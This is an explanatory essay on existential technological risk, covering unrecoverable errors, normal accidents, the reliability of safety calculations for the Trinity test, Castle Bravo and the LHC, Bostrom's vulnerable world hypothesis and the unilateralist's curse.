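The simplest way for technology to increase an act's effects is to release more energy. According to the Future of Humanity Institute brief, the first atomic bomb was about a thousand times as powerful as earlier weapons, and hydrogen bombs were about a thousand times as powerful as that first bomb. The effects of releasing energy are still limited, because an explosion ends and its direct effects weaken with distance.

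Anything that copies itself can escape those limits. If each infected person infects five others, a single case leads to 15,625 new cases in the sixth round of infection. The size of the original release then hardly matters, because the supply of hosts limits the outbreak. The same concern applies to proposed self-replicating machines.

Errors are harder to correct when they cause harm faster than people can notice and respond. Even an enormous harm can leave time for correction if it unfolds slowly. An intercontinental missile launched because of a false alarm would arrive in about half an hour, and nobody could recall it.

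Global connection exposes places that would otherwise escape a disaster. When a disaster stays local, outsiders can send help and avoid repeating the mistake, as other countries did after Chernobyl. Price and ÓhÉigeartaigh compare using a planet-wide technology to putting all one's eggs in one basket. Geoengineering is global by design, and they doubt that any country could confine synthetic biology or artificial intelligence within its borders.

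Geoengineering could also be hard to reverse. Spraying sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, but the greenhouse gases would still be there. If a country did this for decades and then stopped abruptly, the warming it had been masking could return catastrophically fast, so even a government that discovered terrible side effects might be unable to stop safely.

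An error threatens everyone only if it causes severe harm and reaches so widely that no group is left to repair it. The common cold replicates, travels by air and cannot be recalled, but it does little harm, while a hydrogen bomb does immense harm but does not replicate. Because both conditions must be met, the number of unrecoverable errors could stay very small even as technology becomes much more powerful.

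### An illustration with 1,000 undertakings

The numbers here are an illustration and not an estimate of anything. Suppose humanity carries out 1,000 large undertakings, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious error. In a world with weak technology, one error in 10,000 is unrecoverable. The chance of an unrecoverable error is then one in a million for each undertaking, and for all of them together it is:

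1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.0001)^1000 ≈ 0.1%

In a world with powerful technology, one error in 100 is unrecoverable:

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.01)^1000 ≈ 9.5%

People are equally careful in both worlds and should expect about ten errors in each. The total risk differs by a factor of 95 because more of the errors are of the kind that nobody can put right. Greater care can offset this, but it takes a great deal:

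| Share of errors that are unrecoverable | Chance of error per undertaking | Chance of at least one unrecoverable error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | 0.1% |

To return to the original level of risk, people in the powerful world would have to make errors a hundred times less often.

People would also find it hard to tell which world they lived in. The chance of completing all 1,000 undertakings without catastrophe is 99.9% in the safer world and 90.5% in the more dangerous one, so a record without catastrophe is only 1.1 times as likely in the safer world. In either world, such a record would probably include about ten errors, all corrected, and people could easily conclude that errors can always be corrected. If they continued to 10,000 undertakings, the total risk of catastrophe in the more dangerous world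 would reach 63%.

The calculation leaves out two things that would lower the risk. People learn from the errors they survive, so the error rate should fall over time, and better repair methods should reduce the share of errors that are unrecoverable. The calculation also assumes that this share has risen or will rise, which the argument needs to show, but nobody has measured it.

The Future of Humanity Institute brief makes a similar calculation in money. Using a world output of $70 trillion a year and a 3% discount rate, it values all future economic activity at more than $2,000 trillion. It spreads a 10% risk of a technological catastrophe evenly over a century, or 0.1% a year, and assumes that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the total value. The expected loss is at least $200 billion a year. This estimate is proportional to the 10% risk, which reflects the opinions of participants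 at a 2008 conference on global risks in Oxford.

### Accidents that care does not prevent

The table treats the error rate as something people can push as low as they like, but the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems they can't. He classifies systems by two properties, complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways that the designers did not plan and the operators cannot understand at the time. A tightly coupled system has little slack, so a process that has started must finish within a certain time, according to a summary of the book on the patient-safety website PSNet.

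A dam is tightly coupled, so one failing part brings down others, but its parts interact fairly predictably. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. A nuclear power station is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow's central case was the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped, and a relief valve then stuck open, letting coolant escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that the valve had closed. Another instrument led them to think there was too much water in the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Each fault was ordinary, but the operators could not make sense of the combination in time.

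Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help, because each one makes the system more complex. Perrow noted that a test of a new safety system helped cause the Chernobyl disaster. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, Perrow (2011) concluded in *Fukushima and the inevitability of accidents* that some systems with catastrophic potential are too dangerous to exist, because no amount of effort can make them safe.

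This supports the argument from power up to a point. If some rate of error is unavoidable, a technology that can fail unrecoverably will eventually do so unless people stop using it. But that could take ten years or ten thousand, and Perrow's theory gives no way to estimate which. Complexity also doesn't make an accident unrecoverable. At Three Mile Island, the containment building held in most of the radioactive material, and the industry later changed how it trained operators. Perrow also mentions failed regulation and ignored warnings as regular features of major disasters, and people can reduce both.

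Other sociologists point to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled yet have few serious accidents. They attribute this partly to constant practice and to a habit of reporting small mistakes before they grow. If they are right, Perrow was too pessimistic about what organizations can achieve. But such practice is a form of trial and error, and it works because the small mistakes are survivable.

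### Where trial and error still works

Technology can become safer as it grows more powerful, as commercial aviation has. Airliners are larger and faster than they were in the early 1950s and fly far more often, yet the chance of dying on any one flight has fallen many times over. Much of the improvement came from studying failures. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage from the Mediterranean and repeatedly pressurised another Comet's fuselage in a water tank until the metal failed. They traced the problem to metal fatigue, which later designers allowed for. Since 1976, American pilots have also reported mistakes and close calls confidentially to a programme run by NASA. The Future of Humanity Institute brief proposes a similar channel for dangerous research, through which scientists and engineers could report safety concerns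 anonymously.

Aviation could learn from crashes because even the worst one leaves almost everyone in the world alive. There are still other aircraft of the same type to ground and inspect, and the industry has a strong interest in finding the cause.

Beckstead and Ord make a broader version of the same reply, then argue for an exception to it. Over about 150 years, average income in the United Kingdom rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled from about 40 to 80. These figures already reflect the damage from every industrial accident and harmful side effect, so the benefits of technology have plainly outweighed that damage so far. This is strong evidence that societies can manage ordinary technological risks, but much weaker evidence that they can avoid rare unrecoverable errors, because a modest chance of such an error would not have changed the figures unless the error had happened.

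Foresight and repair have also worked on an error with global effects. Manufacturers began to use chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators in the 1930s because they were neither toxic nor flammable. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed to limit CFCs in 1987, and the layer is now slowly recovering. In this case, the ability to predict and detect damage caught up with the power to cause it, closing the lag Jonas described in time for governments to limit the harm.

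In his 1995 Nobel lecture, the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out that bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine. If industry had happened to develop bromine compounds instead of CFCs, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. CFCs did their damage slowly, which gave scientists several decades to find it.

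People can learn about existential risks from near misses and from smaller errors that resemble the early stages of a catastrophe. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow learned how dangerously slow their communications were, and they set up a direct link the following year. Bostrom's statement that there is "no opportunity to learn from errors" is therefore too strong, although nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens.

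People can learn from a near miss only if the danger develops in stages, so that it can stop partway, and someone notices that it did. A weak pathogen that leaks from a laboratory and infects a few people is a warning about the laboratory's safety, but a process that went from harmless to causing worldwide harm in a single step would give no warning. People can also mistake a lucky escape for proof that their safeguards work.

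### Too early to know, too late to change

People may come to understand a danger too late to do much about it. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change early on, when its harmful effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, industries and daily habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. In one of his examples, an early British royal commission thought the most serious problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. Nobody at the time could have predicted the car's larger social effects with enough confidence to justify controls.

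The dilemma describes a tendency and has exceptions. CFCs were in use all over the world when governments agreed to restrict them, and industry found substitutes. Leaded petrol is a less encouraging exception, because governments didn't act on early knowledge of its dangers. Public-health experts warned against it in the 1920s, when it was new, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

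For existential risks the dilemma is worse, because the first conclusive evidence of harm might be the catastrophe itself. That is a reason to act early, but Beckstead and Ord accept that any preparation will be speculative and therefore hard to agree on. The Future of Humanity Institute brief says that many of the risks are too poorly understood for policies aimed at one specific outcome, and recommends research, monitoring and better institutions instead. Delaying a technology is also difficult. Price and ÓhÉigeartaigh observe that leaving a technology unused is a realistic default for geoengineering, but that the prospect of short-term profits gives companies strong reasons to develop many others.

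Collingridge advised people to expect to be wrong, and so to prefer choices that are easy to correct. That means starting with small or contained trials and keeping alternatives available. This is good advice where a small trial reveals what a large one would do. A test of sulphate particles over one region might show how the particles behave, but it could not show how the whole climate would respond to decades of spraying. In such cases, people have to calculate whether an act is safe before they try it, and the calculation may be wrong.

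## How far can a calculation that something is safe be trusted?

Physicists first had to make such a calculation for the atomic bomb. They worried that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that each fusion might release enough energy to set off others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Several soon found persuasive reasons why this could not happen. By the Trinity test in July 1945, the idea was partly a joke, and Enrico Fermi reportedly took bets on whether the bomb would destroy only New Mexico or the entire world. But the flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior administrator of the project, had expected, and he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

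### Could a bomb ignite the air?

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the reasoning in a report of August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. The physicists who cleared the test probably argued in much the same way.

A reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region produces more energy than it loses. Fusing nitrogen nuclei would produce energy, and the fast-moving products would share it with the nuclei and electrons around them. The hot electrons would then give off radiation. Air is transparent to this radiation, so most of it would escape without heating the next region. The three physicists compared the rates of energy production and loss at different temperatures. The ignition point would be the temperature, if any, at which production overtook loss.

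Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They supposed that the nuclei reacted practically every time they collided, and that all the energy released stayed at the site of the reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the margin shrank as the temperature rose. Near 100 billion degrees, losses were less than three times gains, which the physicists found disquieting. The air heated to that temperature would have to fill a sphere about 57 metres in radius, and a bomb able to do this would take up more than 1,000 cubic metres, far more than any bomb then planned. In so large a mass of hot air, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

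They could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning", and they noted that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. They concluded that it was unreasonable to expect a runaway reaction, but that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and good experimental data were lacking.

In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, calculated that igniting the oceans would take a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons and water with about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains. So the conclusion of 1945 was correct, but the people who relied on it had weaker grounds than anyone has today. Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were then extrapolating further from known facts.

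### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a new thermonuclear device at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, according to the laboratory's *66 years ago*. The device produced 15 megatons, and fallout spread over 7,000 square miles.

The authorities evacuated more than 230 people, including 28 American military personnel, from three atolls, according to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*. One of the atolls, Rongelap, became uninhabitable. Its people went home in 1957 but left again in 1985, after reports that the contamination remained. Fallout from American tests might account for 55% of cancers among the 82 people exposed on Rongelap and nearby Ailinginae, according to a projection cited in a press account by Andrew Daniels. The 23 crew members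 of a Japanese tuna boat, the *Daigo Fukuryū Maru*, developed acute radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space.

For decades, the usual explanation was that the designers had overlooked how much tritium the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel would add. Tritium is a form of hydrogen that fuses readily. The fuel also contained lithium-6, which produces tritium when it absorbs a neutron, and lithium-7 does the same if the neutron is fast enough. The explanation is plausible, because physicists' estimate of the lithium-7 effect grew more than sixfold between March and July 1954.

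The often-repeated story that lithium-7 made the Bravo nuclear test much more powerful than predicted is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern Los Alamos computer codes attribute little of Bravo's yield to lithium-7. They asked Livermore for an independent check, and its codes gave similar results. Bates and Chadwick suspect the prediction had some other fault, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme conditions, and think the real reason may never be fully understood. Their paper gives the results without the calculations, so outsiders must take them partly on trust, but agreement between two laboratories is better evidence than the repetition of a story.

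Los Alamos physicists were therefore right that a nuclear explosion wouldn't ignite the atmosphere, but wrong about Bravo's yield. Two cases can't establish how often such calculations fail, but these two used different methods. The ignition study needed only to show that energy losses exceeded gains, so it could use the more dangerous value for every doubtful number. Bravo's designers made a best estimate of the yield, which is a poor guide to the worst case. Anyone deciding which islands to evacuate beforehand needed an upper limit.

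### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even a careful upper limit depends on the argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report which calculates a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster gives the risk on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the soundness of the argument, and read P(X|A) as "the probability of X, given A". The overall probability is then:

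P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose that the argument looks very solid and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw. Suppose too that disaster is unlikely even if there is a flaw, and put that chance at one in a thousand as well. Then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. A refined calculation that gave one in a trillion would hardly change the overall probability. The correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small. If the calculated risk had been one in ten, the same possibility of error would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point.

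If a calculation that puts a risk close to zero is flawed, the true risk could be much higher than calculated but only slightly lower.

The chance that a safety calculation has a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. Another found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. Neither figure applies directly to a safety review in physics, because several experts may check such a review closely and a rounding error rarely changes the conclusion about whether an experiment is safe.

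Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in three places: the general theory, the model that applies it to the case, and the calculation. They count Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old as a failure of theory, because it left out heating from radioactivity, which nobody yet knew about. A calculation error caused NASA to lose a Mars spacecraft in 1999, when one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Their example of a failed model is Bravo, for which they rely on the lithium-7 explanation. If Bates and Chadwick are right, Bravo still shows that a careful prediction can fail when the stakes are high, but nobody knows which part of it failed.

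### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

Ord and colleagues tested their method on two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in the United States and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Both smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Critics feared that a collision might create a microscopic black hole that swallowed the Earth, or "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. They also feared that the vacuum of space might be unstable, so that a collision could start a bubble of a lower-energy state that expanded at the speed of light.

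The main reply is that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, already hit the Earth with more energy than the LHC can produce. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), CERN's official safety assessment, estimates that about 250,000 such particles strike the Earth every second, or more than 3 × 10²² since it formed. About 10¹⁷ collisions were expected in each of the two largest LHC detectors. The review concludes that the Earth has therefore been through the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes, and the Sun, with its larger surface, about a billion.

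The argument has gaps, however. A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving fast and might pass straight through the Earth, whereas two beams that meet head-on could create something slow enough to stay. Safety reviewers therefore turned to denser bodies, such as white dwarfs and neutron stars, which would stop even fast-moving black holes. When RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the argument was also open to the selection effect they raised against arguments from survival in general. They corrected for it and still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues count this as a demonstrated flaw in a major safety argument, though the flaw would be less serious if Thomas is right that arguments from survival need no such correction.

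The strangelet argument shows how small chances of error add up. In 1999 Dar and colleagues calculated that RHIC had less than a 2-in-a-billion chance per year of producing a dangerous strangelet. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the reasoning. If each step had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. The risk from a flawed argument would then stay below the 2-in-a-billion limit only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were less than about 1 in 1.5 million.

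The most extreme figure for the LHC comes from a spoken remark by the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), he mentioned probabilities of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That can only be a value for P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, because nobody can be that sure the argument contains no mistake.

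Ord and colleagues also work backwards from a level of risk that society might accept. If the limit were 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the LHC safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not be the final word on the LHC's safety.

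This seems too pessimistic about the LHC. Even if the report is mistaken, a dangerous black hole could form only if space had extra dimensions of the right size and the black hole were stable and grew quickly. A physicist could reasonably put the probability of that combination well below 0.15%, although this judgement would need its own defence. The LHC has collided protons since 2009 without disaster, but we would expect that whether the risk was one in a million or one in a billion.

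### Does the method justify alarm about everything?

No argument is certain to be sound, so a critic could use the formula to find some risk even in dropping a pencil. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on warnings about AI, links this worry to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger gets money from someone by making a very improbable claim with enormous stakes. If tiny probabilities count, imagining a large enough disaster could justify prohibiting almost anything.

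Ord and colleagues answer that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of destroying the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. This is right about pencils, but it depends mostly on which mechanisms count as plausible, and the formula can't determine that. Physicists had worked out in some detail how a strangelet might grow, which distinguishes strangelets from pencils, but an imaginative person can describe a mechanism for nearly anything. The same doubt applies to inaction, since an abandoned experiment might have taught people something that would later protect them.

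A more damaging criticism is that P(X|not A) is guesswork. The example above changes completely with that number, even when the calculated risk stays at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 500 million |
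| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that nobody has much idea what value to use for the LHC. Their method can therefore show that a tiny calculated risk is unreliable, but it is bad at producing a better estimate. It can still help with a decision, because people can ask how low the unknown value would have to be for the project to be acceptable, and then debate whether it is that low. *Big Bang, Low Bar* adds that rough expert judgements are unavoidable when doing nothing is one of the options.

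The formula also applies to the paper that proposed it. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. The estimate in their example would then be 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion.

### How independent arguments help

A second safety argument helps if it can still hold when the first fails. Suppose that two arguments each put the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only once in a million cases. If the chance of disaster when both fail is one in a thousand, adding the second argument lowers the overall probability of disaster from one in a million to about two in a billion. But if both arguments share an assumption that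 has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the probability is about one in ten million, roughly fifty times higher than with independent flaws.

The case for the LHC's safety has several layers of this sort. For black holes, Ellis and colleagues argue roughly as follows:

1. Under general relativity alone, the LHC could not make black holes. It could do so only if space had extra dimensions.
2. Any black hole it made should vanish almost at once through Hawking radiation, which most physicists accept but no experiment has directly detected. Quantum mechanics supplies another reason to expect this, since a black hole made from colliding particles should be able to decay back into them.
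3. If black holes were stable, most would carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made them too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them, yet both bodies survive.
4. A stable black hole with no charge would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years, or grow fast enough to destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

These layers are not fully independent, but one of the connections strengthens the case for safety. A black hole would lose its charge through physics very similar to that of Hawking radiation. If physicists are wrong about the radiation, they are probably also wrong about the loss of charge, so stable black holes would stay charged and the Earth would have stopped those made by cosmic rays. The evidence from dense stars rests mainly on astronomy, so it could hold even if physicists are wrong about either process.

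The people who made the arguments were less independent. Mangano wrote the detailed study of dense stars with Steven Giddings, and he was also one of the five people who wrote the safety assessment that relied on it, four of whom worked at CERN. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), CERN's group received the study before other scientists could see it, and the argument ultimately depended on eight white dwarfs. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee nevertheless described the group's work as "proof" of safety. Outside physicists had less chance to find a mistake before the group reached its conclusion, though this doesn't make the argument wrong.

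Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations. They also recommend that one team try to demonstrate the danger while another assesses it objectively, and that the two teams then criticize each other's work. Repeating the calculations is better at catching arithmetic errors than at exposing a false theory, because every team may start from the same theory.

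## Could a small group endanger everyone?

Building a hydrogen bomb or a large particle collider takes a lot of money and thousands of skilled staff. Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in his essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that the next dangerous technologies would need neither.

Joy thought the weapons of the twentieth century were hard to obtain because nuclear weapons took rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. Genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would need no large plants or rare materials, so individuals and small groups with enough knowledge could cause terrible accidents or attacks. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Organisms and robots might also copy themselves, whereas a bomb goes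 off only once. And companies were developing the new technologies for profit, while governments had developed most of the old weapons in their own laboratories. Joy proposed giving up some lines of research.

His argument covers three different dangers. Much of his worry about robots was that they would displace people, which doesn't require a small group intent on harm. The claim about individuals fits genetic engineering better, because organisms already copy themselves. Even there, much depends on whether "knowledge" includes the practical skill to follow published instructions, which spreads much more slowly than the instructions themselves.

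Scarce materials have helped keep nuclear weapons away from small groups. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), counts nine states with nuclear weapons, and no private group is known to have had one. The scarcity of the material seems to matter more than secrecy. In 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* published an account of how the hydrogen bomb works, despite a legal challenge from the US government, but nearly half a century later no private group is known to have built even the simpler fission bomb. Enriching uranium with lasers could weaken the protection that scarcity gives, because it might take less energy and a smaller plant, and Bostrom advises scientists not to work on it.

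### The urn of inventions

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he later tried to persuade colleagues not to publish on it. In the thought experiment, Szilard discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Few colleagues will keep quiet unless he explains why the subject is dangerous, but explaining it spreads the secret. A government could close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would wonder why, and some would discover the reason.

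Once people knew how to build the bomb, the authorities might confiscate glass and batteries and watch everyone closely. Even in this optimistic scenario, Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. In his pessimistic scenario, society collapses until nobody can build a bomb, and the danger returns when people relearn how to make glass and electricity.

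Bostrom calls this scenario "easy nukes" and generalizes it with the image of an urn. Each invention is a ball that people draw from the urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball so far to luck rather than care.

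The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that the urn contains at least one black ball. In its more precise form, it predicts that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilization will at some point become extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

1. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone condemns.
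2. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Today 15% would be about 1.2 billion people. That would be a global catastrophe but not necessarily an existential one, so a reader could accept Bostrom's main hypothesis and still think extinction very unlikely. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but mostly leaves it aside.

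He calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### From easy nukes to strangelets

Bostrom describes several ways the world could be vulnerable, and only Type-1 depends on individuals or small groups who want to cause destruction, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual". In a *Type-1* vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that these people will very probably devastate civilization with it. How easy it has to be depends on how much damage one use does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same team could instead make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he would expect somebody to destroy civilization within a few years.

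In a *Type-2a* vulnerability, a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something devastating. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s, both superpowers could count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, partly because neither seemed able to find all of the other's missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have escaped retaliation. Each side would then have had a reason to strike first.

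In a *Type-2b* vulnerability, many people each do a little harm for their own benefit, and the total is devastating. Bostrom imagines a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world warms by 15 or 20 °C instead of 3 °C. No single driver or factory would cause the disaster. He suggests that half the world's people might take a harmful action of this kind even if it saved each less than 1% of their income.

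In a *Type-0* vulnerability, the technology has a hidden danger, and even careful, well-coordinated people would go ahead with it. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly produces strangelets. He excludes cases where rivalry pushes people into a risk they know about. If the Manhattan Project had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere, its leaders might still have tested the bomb for fear that Germany would get one first. Bostrom would class that case as Type-2a.

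Type-1 is roughly misuse, Type-0 is accident, and both forms of Type-2 are structural. The difference matters for prevention because greater caution in a laboratory might avoid a Type-0 disaster but would do almost nothing to stop an outsider from deliberately causing harm.

### A million people with one-in-ten-million odds

A Type-1 danger can be serious even if hardly anyone wants to cause it. Suppose that a million people are able to cause a catastrophe, and that each has a one in ten million chance per year of doing so. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it in a given year is:

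1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

Almost all of these people will live and die without harming anyone, yet the group would produce a catastrophe about once a decade on average. With the same chance per person, the risk depends on how many people have the ability:

| People able to act | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.0% | 63% |
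| 1 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% |
| 10 million | 63% | practically certain |

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody can measure the one-in-ten-million figure. It is the chance that a person wants to do it, tries, and succeeds, and it may differ between those who have the ability and everyone else. Long training and background checks might keep dangerous people out, but someone set on destruction might also seek that training.

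Bostrom argues that even if very few people want universal destruction, a small share of a large population is still a lot of people. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. He also notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. But his figure of one in a million is for people who would destroy a city, possibly for revenge or extortion. An extortionist has little use for a weapon that would kill the extortionist too, so the number who would knowingly use a weapon against all of humanity is probably much smaller.

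Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people, the apocalyptic residual, might cut Type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how destructive a black ball would be. If it let an average person kill at least a million people, the actual number could equally be ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone, a range of about four factors of ten. Halving the residual prevents devastation only if the number of willing people needed to cause it lies between the new total and the old one. That interval spans a factor of two, or about 0.3 of a factor of ten, so the risk falls by 0.3 divided by 4, or roughly 8%.

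Halving each person's chance of acting would still gain time. In the example with a million people, it would lower the yearly risk from 9.5% to 4.9%, although the risk over a century would stay above 99%.

### When everyone means well

A small group can also endanger everyone without meaning to. Suppose that any of 20 countries could cool the Earth with sulphate particles. After studying the idea, nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, which changes the climate for all of them.

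Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this example to describe a problem that arises when any member of a group can act alone. The most optimistic member then decides for everyone, and the more members there are, the more likely it is that the most optimistic one is badly mistaken. Suppose that ten actors all want what is best for the world, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

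1 − (1 − 0.1)^10 ≈ 65%

In the general model, each actor's estimate is the act's true value, V, plus a random error. An actor mistakenly goes ahead if V is negative but the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. The probability of this is p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x. If V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is about 16%. With four such actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

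Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. The highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value, so sensible bidders offer less than their own estimate. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that actors who could take a risky step alone should make a similar correction by asking what it would mean if everyone else had decided against it. In one version of their model, each of four actors should go ahead only if they estimate the step's value at above 1, whereas a single actor could go ahead at any estimate above zero.

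Actors can also agree to vote. If the ten actors in the example followed a majority vote, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,800. This holds only if their errors are independent. If all ten relied on the same report, they would be right or wrong together, and the risk would be 10% with or without a vote.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should be less willing to act alone. Their clearest historical case is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland. But Bostrom and colleagues accept that history doesn't clearly favour the principle, because mavericks have also brought a good deal of progress. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon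 Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, treats this admission as a serious weakness in their case.

They reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures. They also suggest that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public as well as the officials who had access. A stronger reply, at least for existential risks, is that people could correct most past mistakes, so a long record of useful rebellion is weak evidence about irreversible acts.

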